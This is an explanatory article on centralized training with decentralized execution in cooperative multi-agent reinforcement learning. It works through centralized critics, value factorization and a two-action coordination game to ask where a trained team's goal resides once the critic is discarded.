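# Centralized training with decentralized execution, and where a trained team's goal resides

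## How a team is trained together and then acts apart

Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) is a way to train a team of artificial agents by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. During training, the learning procedure may use information about every member, and often the true state of the simulated world. After training, each member acts alone on what it can observe. CTDE suits teams that can practise in a simulator but cannot share everything they sense once they are at work, such as robots with a slow radio link. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) describes CTDE methods as the most common in the field. Because the members train together but then act separately, it is hard to say where the team's goal resides once training is over.

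### Learning by trial

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and puts out actions, whether or not it has aims of its own. Its policy is the rule, today usually a neural network, that picks its next action based on its history of observations and actions. After each action the environment gives a number called the reward, and the learner tries to find a policy with a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, for example, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.729 to the return. The value of a situation under a given policy is the expected return from there onward.

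Nobody labels the right action. The learner tries something, compares what followed with its own estimate, and adjusts. Q-learning, the best-known method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After a reward r and a new state s′ it makes the change

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where α is a step size, γ is the discount factor and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. If the old estimate was 1, the reward 0 and the best estimate in the new state 2, then with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 the bracket comes to 0.8 and the estimate rises to 1.08. To act, the agent picks the action with the highest score. Policy gradient methods instead store the policy itself and nudge its parameters so that actions with good returns become more likely. Many of them use a second network to estimate value; the policy then goes by the name of actor and the estimator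 by the name of critic. The critic supplies corrections during learning, but the actor can pick an action without it.

### The cooperative problem

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) gives the example of two robots pushing a box together. Communication takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so a planner has to work out what each robot should do between messages, when it can rely only on its own sensors. The paper's model for such problems, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), is still the standard one.

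A Dec-POMDP consists of n agents, a set of states with a starting distribution, and for each agent a set of actions and a set of possible observations. The transition function gives the probability of moving from state s to s′ when the agents take the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The observation function gives the probability of each combination of observations after that move. The reward function R(s, a) gives one number for the whole team. The definition also includes a time horizon or a discount factor. At every step, all agents act simultaneously, the state changes, each agent receives its private observation, and the team receives its single reward. For the robots, the reward might be 1 when the box reaches its mark, regardless of which robot pushed harder.

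A solution is a joint policy, meaning one policy per member taken together. Agent i's policy πᵢ reads only its own history hᵢ, the record of its own past actions and observations, so the probability of a joint action is a product:

π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

Under the product form, the members' random choices are independent given their histories, so two agents cannot both follow one coin toss unless both have observed the coin. This restriction does not lower the best performance the team can achieve, since, as Amato notes, every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic. The main difficulty is private information. If every member could observe the full state, one could solve the problem as though for a single agent and give each member its part of the solution. With private observations, each member has to act well across all the situations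 its partners might be in.

### What the trainer has and what the team keeps

During training, the agents already act on local information, as they will during execution. At each step, every agent chooses an action based on its own history, then receives its own observation. The training algorithm collects the joint history, joint action, joint observation and team reward, and possibly the underlying state. It can also use information that no agent will have during execution, such as the parameters of the other agents' policies.

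| Item | During training | When the team acts |
|---|---|---|
| True state of the world | Open to the trainer, if the simulator exposes it | Hidden, except for what observations reveal |
| Histories and actions | Open to the trainer for all members | Each agent has only its own |
| Team reward | Drives the updates | Not an input to any policy |
| Centralized critic: an estimate of future team reward from all members' information | Learns alongside the policies | Absent |
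| Mixing network: combines per-agent scores into one estimate of team value | Learns alongside the scores | Absent |
| Per-agent networks | Change with each update | Present, one per agent, with frozen parameters |

A system normally has either a critic or a mixing network, because the two usually belong to different families of methods. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, state the general rule that training may use extra information to make learning easier, so long as the policies do not use it at test time. Actor-critic methods satisfy this rule easily because the critic is separate from the policy, so the engineer can discard it after training. Q-learning uses the same function to estimate value and choose actions, and that function generally cannot take different inputs in training and at test time. Value factorization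 solves this problem by building the team estimate from per-agent scores, which the agents can keep after training.

Agents trained together sometimes share the same network parameters. In some experiments in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Foerster, Assael and colleagues trained a single network for all the agents. At execution each agent ran its own copy, with its own internal memory and its own index number as an input, so agents with identical parameters could still behave differently. The part of the system used only in training can also be something other than a network. In another of the paper's methods, agents sent each other real-valued messages during training, and error signals passed back through the channel from receiver to sender. At execution the channel carried only discrete symbols, and error signals no longer passed back.

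### From planning to deep learning

The idea of deriving a solution for the whole team and then assigning each member its part is older than the learning methods. Amato traces it to work on team decisions by Marschak in 1955 and Radner in 1962. Bernstein and colleagues applied it to sequential problems, describing it as "centralized planning for distributed agents". In *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011, first version 2008), Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis then studied whether the Q-values of single-agent planning carry over to this setting, and how to extract policies from them.

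A planner of this sort starts with a model of the world, which a learner has to do without. In *Rehearsal Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Decentralized Plans*, Kraemer and Banerjee (2013) addressed this by letting agents rehearse with information that would be unavailable later, provided the learned policies did not explicitly rely on it. They reported fast, near-optimal performance on many existing benchmark problems. In a follow-up, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Rehearsal for Decentralized Planning* (2016), they found that their method produced better policies than an existing approximate solver on most of the problems they tried, though its way of representing policies did not scale as well.

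Deep learning researchers took up the idea at about the same time. The 2016 communication experiments were already labeled "centralised learning but decentralised execution", with credit to the planning literature. In 2017, Lowe and colleagues published MADDPG, and Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues published COMA in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. Both methods use centralized critics. The factorization methods VDN and QMIX followed, VDN in 2017 and QMIX in 2018.

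Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) has no agreed definition. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) called the idea "quite vague" and wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had formally defined it. The remark remains in his longer text of September 2026. He interprets CTDE broadly, as covering any information or coordination during learning that is unavailable during execution. Under that interpretation, a team that only shares parameters qualifies, while a team whose members only agree on a set of random seeds beforehand is a borderline case. The vagueness matters for the question of where a team's goal resides, because an argument that relies on the centralized critic does not automatically apply to a team that never had one.

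### Acting as one, learning alone

CTDE falls between two simpler arrangements. Under fully centralized control, a single controller reads every observation and chooses every action, both during training and afterwards. This handles coordination, but it requires constant communication, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions. Under independent learning, each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. Because the others are also learning, the environment changes in ways the agent's own behavior does not explain. Lowe and colleagues identify this as a main reason standard methods perform poorly.

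*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measures how much performance a team loses when its agents act separately. The agents inspected and repaired four deteriorating components, a problem small enough for the researchers to compute a near-optimal central plan for comparison. When the system needed all four components, decentralized algorithms fell short of that plan by 0.3 percent on average. When any one working component was enough, the average loss rose to 10.3 percent, and even the best algorithm lost 6.3 percent. Redundancy presumably increases the loss because the agents must settle, without communicating, which of them should do the work.

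### The two-action game

A much smaller problem is enough to make the question about goals precise. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, neither observing the other's choice, and the team receives one reward:

| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 0 | 2 |

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) analyzes a game with these payoffs. As a Dec-POMDP, the game has one state, one step and no informative observations, so each agent's policy is a single number, the probability of playing 1. If this probability is p for agent 1 and q for agent 2, the expected team reward is 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Two agents that toss fair coins earn 0.75 on average, which is less than they would earn by settling on either matching pair.

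If an agent's partner plays 1 with probability q, the agent's expected reward is 2q for playing 1 and 1 − q for playing 0, so playing 1 is better only if q exceeds one third. "Both play 0" is therefore stable, meaning that neither agent gains by switching alone, even though "both play 1" gives twice the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues contrast this with a single agent that picks both actions and would always choose the pair with a reward of 2. Two agents that each respond best to the other can end up at either pair.

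When this team is trained centrally, the trainer records both actions and the reward over many rounds, and an accurate centralized critic learns the four numbers in the table. Suppose training succeeds, with p = q = 1, and the engineers freeze the policies and deploy them without the critic. Each agent then follows a rule that amounts to "play 1". Neither rule includes the payoff of 2, the penalty for a mismatch, or any reference to the other agent.

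### Three places to look for the goal

A system is goal-directed, roughly, if it acts as it does because of what its actions bring about. During training, the critic, or the combined estimate in a factored system, was the only component that represented the whole team's expected reward. That component is gone by the time the team acts. Yet the two agents still collect 2 every round, and an observer might understandably say that the pair is pursuing the larger reward.

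One answer is that the goal-directedness is in the training process. The learning procedure changed the policies based on the rewards their actions received, and the frozen policies carry out what was learned. On this view, the policies contain "play 1" because two 1s received a reward of 2 in training, but that reward explains how the policies were formed, not anything they do now.

A rival answer is based on the team's joint behavior at execution. Jørgensen and colleagues ascribe collective agency to a group when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what the group does. This test does not require a leader or a critic inside the team, but a shared reward is not enough to pass it. In their analysis, the pair of best-responding agents in the two-action game does not count as one best-responding agent, because the pair has two stable outcomes and the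 single agent has one.

The goal may also have no single location. Training, the team and the individual member could each be described in terms of goals, without any of them being where the goal really resides. Jørgensen and colleagues raise a similar possibility about human minds, that if a mind is itself made up of smaller agents, as some philosophers and computer scientists have argued, no level of description is the privileged one for locating agency.

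The difference between these answers matters because the payoffs can change. Suppose someone swaps them after training, so that two 0s earn a reward of 2 and two 1s earn 1. The frozen pair keeps playing 1 and now earns half of what it could. Further training might move the pair to 0, but it might not, because neither agent gains by switching alone. Anyone who claims that the pair was pursuing the larger reward has to explain why it keeps playing 1 after the larger reward has moved to 0.

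## What a centralized critic does to the policies it trains

In an actor-critic system, most of the corrections that shape the policies come from the critic. A centralized critic for the two-action game can represent that two 1s yield a higher reward than two 0s, but the policies mostly do not acquire that ranking. A single training step is enough to show why.

### One training step

The trainer first runs the current policies in the simulator and records the joint history h, the joint action a, the team reward r and, if available, the state s.

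The trainer then fits the critic to this experience. The critic Q(h, a) estimates the team's expected return if it takes joint action a after joint history h and follows its current policies from then on. The target is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step, r + γQ(h′, a′), and the trainer adjusts the critic's parameters to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the target. In COMA, Foerster and colleagues blend targets that look one, two and more steps ahead, and compute them with an older copy of the critic so that the target does not shift at every update.

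After that the trainer updates the policies. For agent i, it moves the policy parameters θᵢ in the direction

gᵢ = E[ Q(h, a) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ]

where E is the average over the recorded experience and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θᵢ. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and the critic's estimate sets how far to move. The critic's input covers the whole team, but the policy on the right of the formula still depends only on agent i's own history.

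The trainer now collects new experience, because the critic's estimates were for the old policies. The loop repeats until performance stops improving, and then the engineers keep the policies and discard the critic.

Independent actor-critic training differs only in replacing Q(h, a) with Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), which estimates the same team return from agent i's own history and action.

In the two-action game, suppose a single parameter θ sets agent 1's probability of playing 1, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient of the log-probability is then 1 − p when agent 1 plays 1 and −p when it plays 0. Suppose also that both agents choose each action with probability 0.5. If both play 1, the centralized critic gives 2 and θ changes by 2 × 0.5 = 1, times the step size. If both play 0, the critic gives 1 and θ changes by −0.5, times the step size. After either mismatch, the critic gives 0 and θ doesn't change.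 The four cases are equally likely, so θ increases on average by 0.125 times the step size, which makes agent 1 more likely to play 1.

### COMA, MADDPG and MAPPO

Leaving θ alone after a mismatch wastes information. If agent 1 played 0 while its partner played 1, switching would have earned 2. More generally, a shared reward does not reveal how much each member contributed to it, a difficulty that researchers call the credit assignment problem. COMA tackles it by subtracting a counterfactual baseline from the critic's estimate:

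Aᵢ(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) Q(h, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ))

The term a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, which are held fixed, and the sum runs over every action a′ᵢ that agent i could have taken. The result, called the advantage, is how much more agent i's action earns than its policy would have earned on average against the same partners. If the partner plays 1, a policy that chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability has a baseline of 1, the average of 2 and 0, so playing 1 has an advantage of 1 and playing 0 has an advantage of −1.

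Difference rewards, an older technique, compare the team reward with the reward the team would have received if one agent had taken a default action. This requires extra simulation, and someone has to choose the default. COMA gets the comparison from the critic instead. Its network takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each action of agent i. With ten agents and five actions each, the network needs five outputs rather than one for each of the nearly ten million joint actions.

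The baseline does not depend on agent i's own action, so it adds zero to the gradient on average. The table shows the change in agent 1's θ, before multiplying by the step size, when both agents toss fair coins.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Centralized critic | Centralized critic with COMA's baseline | Agent 1's own critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
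| 0, 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Average | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| Variance | 0.297 | 0.141 | 0.141 |

With COMA's baseline, a mismatch does move the policy, and the variance falls by about half. The remaining variance comes entirely from agent 2's action, since θ rises by 0.5 whenever agent 2 plays 1 and falls by 0.25 whenever it plays 0. With agent 1's own critic, the change in θ depends only on agent 1's action. Subtracting a baseline of 0.75, the average reward, from that critic's estimates would raise θ by 0.125 every time and remove the variance.

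Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with one agent controlling each unit and a sharply reduced field of view. They reported that COMA performed significantly better on average than other multi-agent actor-critic methods, and that its best agents were competitive with centralized controllers that had access to the full state.

MADDPG gives each agent its own centralized critic, which takes in every agent's observations and actions but estimates only that agent's return. This lets Lowe and colleagues train agents with different or even opposed rewards. In a team with a single shared reward, all the critics estimate the same quantity, so having several adds little in principle. MADDPG also works with continuous actions, such as how hard to push. Each policy outputs one definite action, and the trainer calculates how the critic's estimate would change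 if that action shifted slightly, then adjusts the policy to raise the estimate.

The argument for giving the critic every agent's actions is that this makes the learning problem stationary. Given the state and all the actions, the probabilities of the next state are the same no matter which policies produced those actions, so old experience stays usable as the policies change.

Lowe and colleagues also argued that plain policy gradients get worse quickly as teams grow. In their example, N agents each toss a fair coin and earn 1 if all the coins match. They state that the chance of a single sample's gradient pointing in the right direction shrinks in proportion to 0.5 to the power N. The example does not quite work, because with fair coins the gradient contributions from "all 0" and "all 1" cancel, so the true gradient is zero. Rewarding only "all 1" fixes this. With ten agents, only one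 round in 1,024 then produces a nonzero update.

The third method, multi-agent proximal policy optimization (MAPPO), changes what the critic estimates. Its shared value function V(h) takes no actions as input. It estimates the return from the current situation onward, and the trainer obtains the advantage by comparing this estimate with the rewards that followed. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which the value function receives the joined-up inputs of all agents and gives one estimate for each of them. The policy update maximizes

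E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) ]

where A is the advantage and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With ε = 0.2, an action that had probability 0.5 and turned out well gains nothing further from this objective once its probability passes 0.6. The clipping guards against large jumps in the policy.

IPPO, the independent version, uses the same objective, but each agent's value function receives only that agent's input. In the two-action game there is nothing to observe, so the value functions in both algorithms learn the same number, 0.75 when each agent chooses by a fair coin flip, and MAPPO and IPPO become the same algorithm. What the critic represents depends on the algorithm. COMA's critic would contain the payoff of 2 as a separate entry, whereas MAPPO's would contain only the average payoff under the current policies.

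### The same gradient on average

All three columns of the table have the same average, and they would even if the coins were not fair. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proved that centralized and decentralized critics give decentralized policies the same expected gradient once both have learned their true values. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) restated the proof under assumptions closer to ordinary practice and extended the analysis to critics that use the state.

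The proof has two steps. First, an agent's own critic, when accurate, equals the centralized critic averaged over everything the agent cannot observe:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ]

Second, the term ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) in the policy gradient depends only on hᵢ and aᵢ, so for any given hᵢ and aᵢ one can average Q(h, a) over the partners' histories and actions before multiplying. That average is Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), which turns the centralized formula into the independent one. The averaging over partners happens while the critic learns if the critics are independent, and while the policy learns if the critic is centralized.

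In the two-action game, the slope of the expected team reward with respect to p is

2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

A centralized critic gives the values 2, 1 and 0, which agent 2's behavior then weights by q and 1 − q. Agent 1's own critic gives values that already include those weights: 2q for playing 1 and 1 − q for playing 0. With either critic, the expected value of playing 1 minus that of playing 0 is 3q − 1. Multiplying this by p(1 − p) converts the slope in p to a slope in θ and gives the 0.125 in the table. Similarly, agent 2's gradient has the same sign as 3p − 1.

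Suppose training starts at p = q = 0.2. Both slopes are −0.4, so both agents play 1 less often. This makes the slopes more negative, and the process continues until both agents always play 0, for a reward of 1. Nothing looks wrong during training, because the expected reward rises from 0.72 to 1. If training starts at p = q = 0.5 instead, both slopes are +0.5 and the agents reach a reward of 2. The critic is equally accurate in both cases.

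By contrast, a single controller that learns one probability for each of the four joint actions reaches a reward of 2 from the fair-coin start and from the start that matches two independent agents at 0.2. In the second case, its initial probabilities are 0.64 for two 0s, 0.04 for two 1s and 0.16 for each mismatch. It first moves mainly toward two 0s, because that pair is common and has a higher reward than the average of 0.72. As mismatches become rare, the average reward rises above 1, which makes two 0s worse than average, and the controller shifts toward two 1s. The separate agents cannot do this because they have no parameter for "both play 1". Agent 1 can only play 1 more often, which usually produces a mismatch because its partner mostly plays 0.

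The standard test for this problem is the Climb Game, which has three actions per agent:

| | Agent 1: first | Agent 1: second | Agent 1: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: first | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: second | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: third | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If both agents start by choosing at random, agent 1's three actions are worth about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 on average. The third action is also best for agent 2, at 1.7. The penalties lower the average value of the actions that can earn 11, a situation researchers call a shadowed equilibrium. In 50 runs per method, Lyu and colleagues found that teams with a centralized critic and teams with independent critics both settled on the pair of actions worth 5, while a centralized controller always found the pair worth 11.

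Bhustali and colleagues trained each algorithm 30 times on a 25-step version of the game, in which a perfect score was 275. Their two fully centralized controllers reached it consistently. Teams with a centralized critic often ended at 175, which is 7 per step, and the runs that reached 275 were outliers. The difference between 5 and 7 probably reflects how far learning went. From the pair of actions that scores 5, agent 2 raises the score to 6 by switching to its second action, and agent 1 then raises it to 7 by doing the same.

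Another of their algorithms helps isolate the cause because it gave every actor the whole team's information, in both training and execution, but still chose each agent's action separately. It too settled on 175 every time. Bhustali and colleagues suggest that choosing actions separately may be the cause. The two-action game is consistent with that explanation, since the pair can't directly raise the probability of a joint action, and giving the critic or the policies more information wouldn't change that.

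A centralized critic may represent the better outcome, but it does not make the policies choose as a team. Training raises the team reward from the current policies, one agent's adjustment at a time, so it can stop at the worse of two local optima even when the critic correctly estimates the value of the better one.

### Why the centralized critic is noisier

The two gradients are equal on average, but Lyu and colleagues proved that the centralized critic's gradient has at least as much variance as the independent critic's, again assuming accurate critics. The extra variance comes from the variation in Q(h, a) that remains when hᵢ and aᵢ are fixed, partly because partners choose their actions at random and partly because what they have observed can differ.

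The paper's example of the first source of variance, the Morning Game, is close to the two-action game. One agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. The reward is 3 for cereal with milk, 1 for pickles with vodka and 0 for the other combinations. When both agents choose at random, the first agent's own critic always assigns cereal a value of 1.5, while a centralized critic assigns it 3 or 0, depending on whether the partner picks milk or vodka. Over 200 trials per method, the gradient's variance within a training run was zero with independent critics and above zero with the centralized one.

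Lyu and colleagues illustrated the second source of variance with a guessing game in which each agent tries to guess what the other has observed. Two right guesses score 10, two wrong ones score −10 and anything else scores 0. No policy can do better than chance, and an agent's own critic always estimates 0. The centralized critic can distinguish the three outcomes, so its estimates vary between 10, 0 and −10, with a variance of 50. This variation doesn't help the policies, because they don't have the information needed to distinguish the outcomes.

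A centralized critic has steadier learning targets because its inputs include the partners' actions, which then no longer look random. But the variation removed from the critic's targets passes into the policies' updates, so the common argument that centralized critics reduce variance is only half right.

### Critics that use only the state

The equal-gradient result covers critics that take histories as input. Many systems instead give the critic the true state of the simulated world, which is shorter and easier to learn from. Lyu and colleagues proved in the 2024 paper that a critic using the state can push the policies in the wrong direction even on average.

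A critic that receives only the state must give the same value to every history that can lead to that state, even when the returns that follow differ. For example, two teams may face the same state when only one has gathered the evidence it needs, and they will then act differently and earn different returns.

The paper works this out on Dec-Tiger, a standard problem with two agents and two doors, one of which hides a tiger. At each step, an agent can listen or open a door. When both listen, the team's reward is −2, and each agent gets a signal that is right 85 percent of the time. The reward is 20 if both open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door, and −100 if they open different doors. Suppose both agents listen twice, and then each opens the door its own signals favor, tossing a coin if they tie. At the start, listening has a true value of −16.175, which is low because the agents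 often open different doors. The state critic estimates this value at −18.175, wherever the tiger is.

The missing 2 is the penalty for one extra listen. The state does not record how often the agents have already listened. Two of every three steps are listens, so the state critic's estimate assumes that listening continues with probability two thirds each time, which gives an average of three listens.

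Later in the episode the error is much larger. If both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, the right-hand door is safe with probability 0.999, and listening once more before opening it is worth about 18. (The paper's figure of 19.93 omits the penalty for that listen.) The state critic's estimate is still −18.175, so it gives the policies no signal that the evidence they collected was worth anything.

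Lyu and colleagues proved that giving the critic both the history and the state removes the bias. This gives the noisiest gradient of the unbiased options, but they recommend it as the default for an unfamiliar task. *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar system, CRONA, whose critic combines the global state with predictions made from the agents' own observations. The two-action game has one state and no history for a critic to leave out, so this kind of bias cannot arise there.

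### How the critics compare in experiments

In both papers, Lyu and colleagues trained teams on a wide range of common test problems, mostly with 20 runs per method. On most problems, including several StarCraft battles, centralized and independent history-based critics performed about equally well. Where they differed, the centralized critic was usually less stable.

In Dec-Tiger, teams with a centralized critic stopped listening and learned to open an agreed door at the first step. That earns −15 on average, which is poor but avoids the −100 penalty for opening different doors. Teams with independent critics did better. In Capture Target, where agents must catch a moving target simultaneously, teams with a centralized critic fell behind those with independent critics as the researchers enlarged the grid to 12 by 12, which widened the range of what an agent's partners might have observed.

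Move Box resembles the two-action game. Two agents must push a heavy box together, either to a near target worth 10 or to a far one worth 100. Teams trained with either history-based critic settled on the near target, while teams trained with the theoretically flawed state-only critic reached the far one. Lyu and colleagues regard this as a special case in which bias and variance happened to help a team escape a poor solution. State-only critics also did best in most of the StarCraft scenarios, where distant units that an agent cannot observe rarely matter to its decision.

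Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 reach different conclusions. Two strongly favor the shared value function. *CoRe-MARL* (2026) trained MAPPO and IPPO for 30,000 episodes on a redistribution task where agents try to keep service high and even across a network. Mean reward over the last 100 episodes was −5.68 for MAPPO and −17.81 for IPPO. At the final checkpoint, the trained MAPPO policies had a smaller lead, providing 11.4 percent more service overall and 31 percent more at the worst-served center. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) reports 1.92 for MAPPO and −23.19 for IPPO after 5,000 episodes in a single environment.

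*TABX* (2026), which introduces a fast battle simulator, found both methods strong in most scenarios. IPPO performed better in three of them. The paper concludes that the benefit of centralized value learning depends on what the agents can observe and what state information the trainer has.

The inspection and repair study by Bhustali and colleagues offers a closer comparison because it tests two pairs of algorithms, and the two in each pair differ mainly in the critic's input. One pair is MAPPO and IPPO, and the other is an actor-critic method that reuses old experience, run with either a centralized critic or independent ones. The figures are expected costs from the best of ten training runs, so lower is better.

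| Components the system needs | Near-optimal central plan | MAPPO | IPPO | Reused experience, centralized critic | Reused experience, independent critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 50.41 | 54.16 | 54.75 | 53.58 | 57.90 |
| 2 of 4 | 138.59 | 148.06 | 145.99 | 146.39 | 146.67 |
| 3 of 4 | 303.93 | 310.36 | 310.63 | 310.48 | 312.59 |
| 4 of 4 | 747.54 | 748.22 | 749.16 | 748.78 | 756.81 |

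The centralized critic has the lower cost in seven of the eight comparisons, but the differences are below 1.5 percent except in the first row, where the gap is 8 percent. Taking the best of ten runs also hides how much the results vary between runs. When one working component was enough, MAPPO's results varied more than IPPO's.

### How a critic can still change the outcome

If the expected gradients are equal, the large gaps in the two studies that favor MAPPO need an explanation. The theorem assumes that the critics have already learned the true values, which no critic has done in a real training run. It also compares average gradients, but a team in training follows one particular sequence of noisy steps. In a game with two stable outcomes, either difference can determine which outcome the team reaches.

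Suppose the two-action game starts at p = 0.6 and q = 0.2. Agent 2 has reason to play 1 more often, so q rises, while agent 1's slope stays negative until q passes one third. With accurate critics, the pair ends at two 1s. A centralized critic that has learned the four payoffs needs no correction as q rises, because the reward for two 1s is still 2. Agent 1's own critic has learned an expected reward of 0.4 for playing 1, which becomes outdated whenever q changes. If that critic lags, it keeps lowering p after q has passed one third, and a long enough lag leads the pair to two 0s. Lyu and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in general: in practice, centralized critics tend to be less biased because their values are easier to keep current, but they make policy updates noisier.

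Noise can also help a team reach the higher reward. Suppose both agents play 1 with probability 0.3, just below the threshold of one third, and the step size is 0.2. Both will play 1 in 9 percent of rounds. After such a round, a centralized critic without a baseline raises each agent's probability to about 0.36, which is above the threshold, so the average gradient then leads to the reward of 2. Independent critics raise the probabilities only to about 0.32, and the average gradient pushes them back down. A noisy critic can also push a team away from the higher reward.

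Credit assignment affects the policies in the same way. COMA's baseline doesn't change the average gradient, but it changes how much the trainer can learn from a limited number of rounds, and the benefit should grow with the number of partners exploring at once. In MAPPO, clipping treats large and small updates differently, so two critics with the same average gradient may produce different average changes in the policy.

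These effects influence which policies a team ends up with, but they do not put the critic's ranking of outcomes into the policies. In the two-action game, a pair of policies that reached p = q = 1 with a centralized critic is identical to a pair that reached it with independent critics, so inspecting the frozen policies could not show which kind of critic was used.

Larger networks can retain more of the critic after training. In CRONA, the policies and the critic share the layers that process observations and summarize the history, and both the policy gradient and the critic's errors adjust those layers. Only the final part of the network is separate. Discarding the critic therefore removes the part that outputs the team's expected return, but the shared layers it helped train stay in the policies.

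## How value factorization gives each member a share of the team's value

With value factorization, each agent keeps the action scores that training combined into an estimate of the team's value, rather than only a rule such as "play 1". During execution, it takes the action it scores highest. If anything carries the team's goal from training into execution, these scores are a natural candidate.

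### Adding up the scores

The simplest method, value decomposition networks (VDN), estimates the team's value as a sum:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

The trainer has no separate target for any one agent's score. It adds up the scores of the actions the agents took, compares the sum with a target based on the team reward, and passes the error back to every agent's network. The loss is

[ r + γ Σ max Qᵢ(h′ᵢ, a′ᵢ) − Σ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ]²

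where the first sum uses each agent's highest score at the next step. The highest possible sum comes from the highest individual scores, so the trainer never has to search through joint actions.

The two-action game has no next step, so the target is the reward. Suppose all scores start at 0 and the step size is 0.1. If both agents play 1, the reward is 2 and the sum is 0, so each agent's score for 1 rises to 0.2. If agent 1 then plays 1 while agent 2 plays 0, the reward is 0 and the sum is 0.2, so agent 1's score for 1 falls to 0.18 and agent 2's score for 0 falls to −0.02. Both scores fall by the same amount because the trainer uses the same error to update them.

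Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out where this process ends up. If every agent can identify the state s and the agents explored independently, the best-fitting scores are

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[ y | s, aᵢ ] − ((n − 1)/n) E[ y | s ] + wᵢ(s)

Here y is the training target. The first term averages y over the partners' actions in the data, and the second subtracts a fraction of y's overall average. The wᵢ(s) can take any values that sum to zero across the agents.

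When agents choose actions uniformly at random in the two-action game, an agent earns an average of 0.5 when it plays 0 and 1 when it plays 1, and the overall average is 0.75. Setting wᵢ to zero gives each agent a score of 0.125 for playing 0 and 0.625 for playing 1. The two agents' scores sum to 0.25 when both play 0, 0.75 when they play different actions, and 1.25 when both play 1.

These estimates are poor, since every entry is off by 0.75 and a mismatch wrongly gets a higher value than two 0s. But the best pair of actions still has the highest estimate, so agents that each choose their highest-scoring action both play 1 and collect 2. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a game in which VDN's estimates are off by 8 in every entry. More data does not help, because no sum of individual scores can match the payoffs.

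### The Individual-Global-Max condition

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave a name to the property that lets the agents choose separately. Scores and a team estimate satisfy the Individual-Global-Max (IGM) condition if the agents' separate best choices form the best joint choice:

argmax Q(h, a) = ( argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) )

A sum always satisfies this for the estimate it produces. That does not guarantee that the estimate is highest where the reward is highest.

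QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network, which is more flexible but still satisfies the condition. The network takes the chosen actions' scores as input, and its weights are never negative, so raising one agent's score can never lower the team estimate. If each agent picks its highest-scoring action, the joint action therefore has the highest estimate, and the agents can act without the mixing network. A second network generates the weights from the true state, so the mix can change from state to state. The loss has the same form as before, with the mixed estimate in place of the sums.

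For the two-action game with uniform data, the best fits are:

| Joint action | Reward | Best sum of scores (VDN) | Best monotonic mix (QMIX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Mismatch | 0 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Both play 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |

QMIX can match the value of the best pair exactly, but it cannot value two 0s above a mismatch. Agent 1's better action depends on what agent 2 does, but agent 1's two scores rank its actions in the same order either way. Amato notes that QMIX's factorization should fail in general when an agent's choice depends on what others do at the same step.

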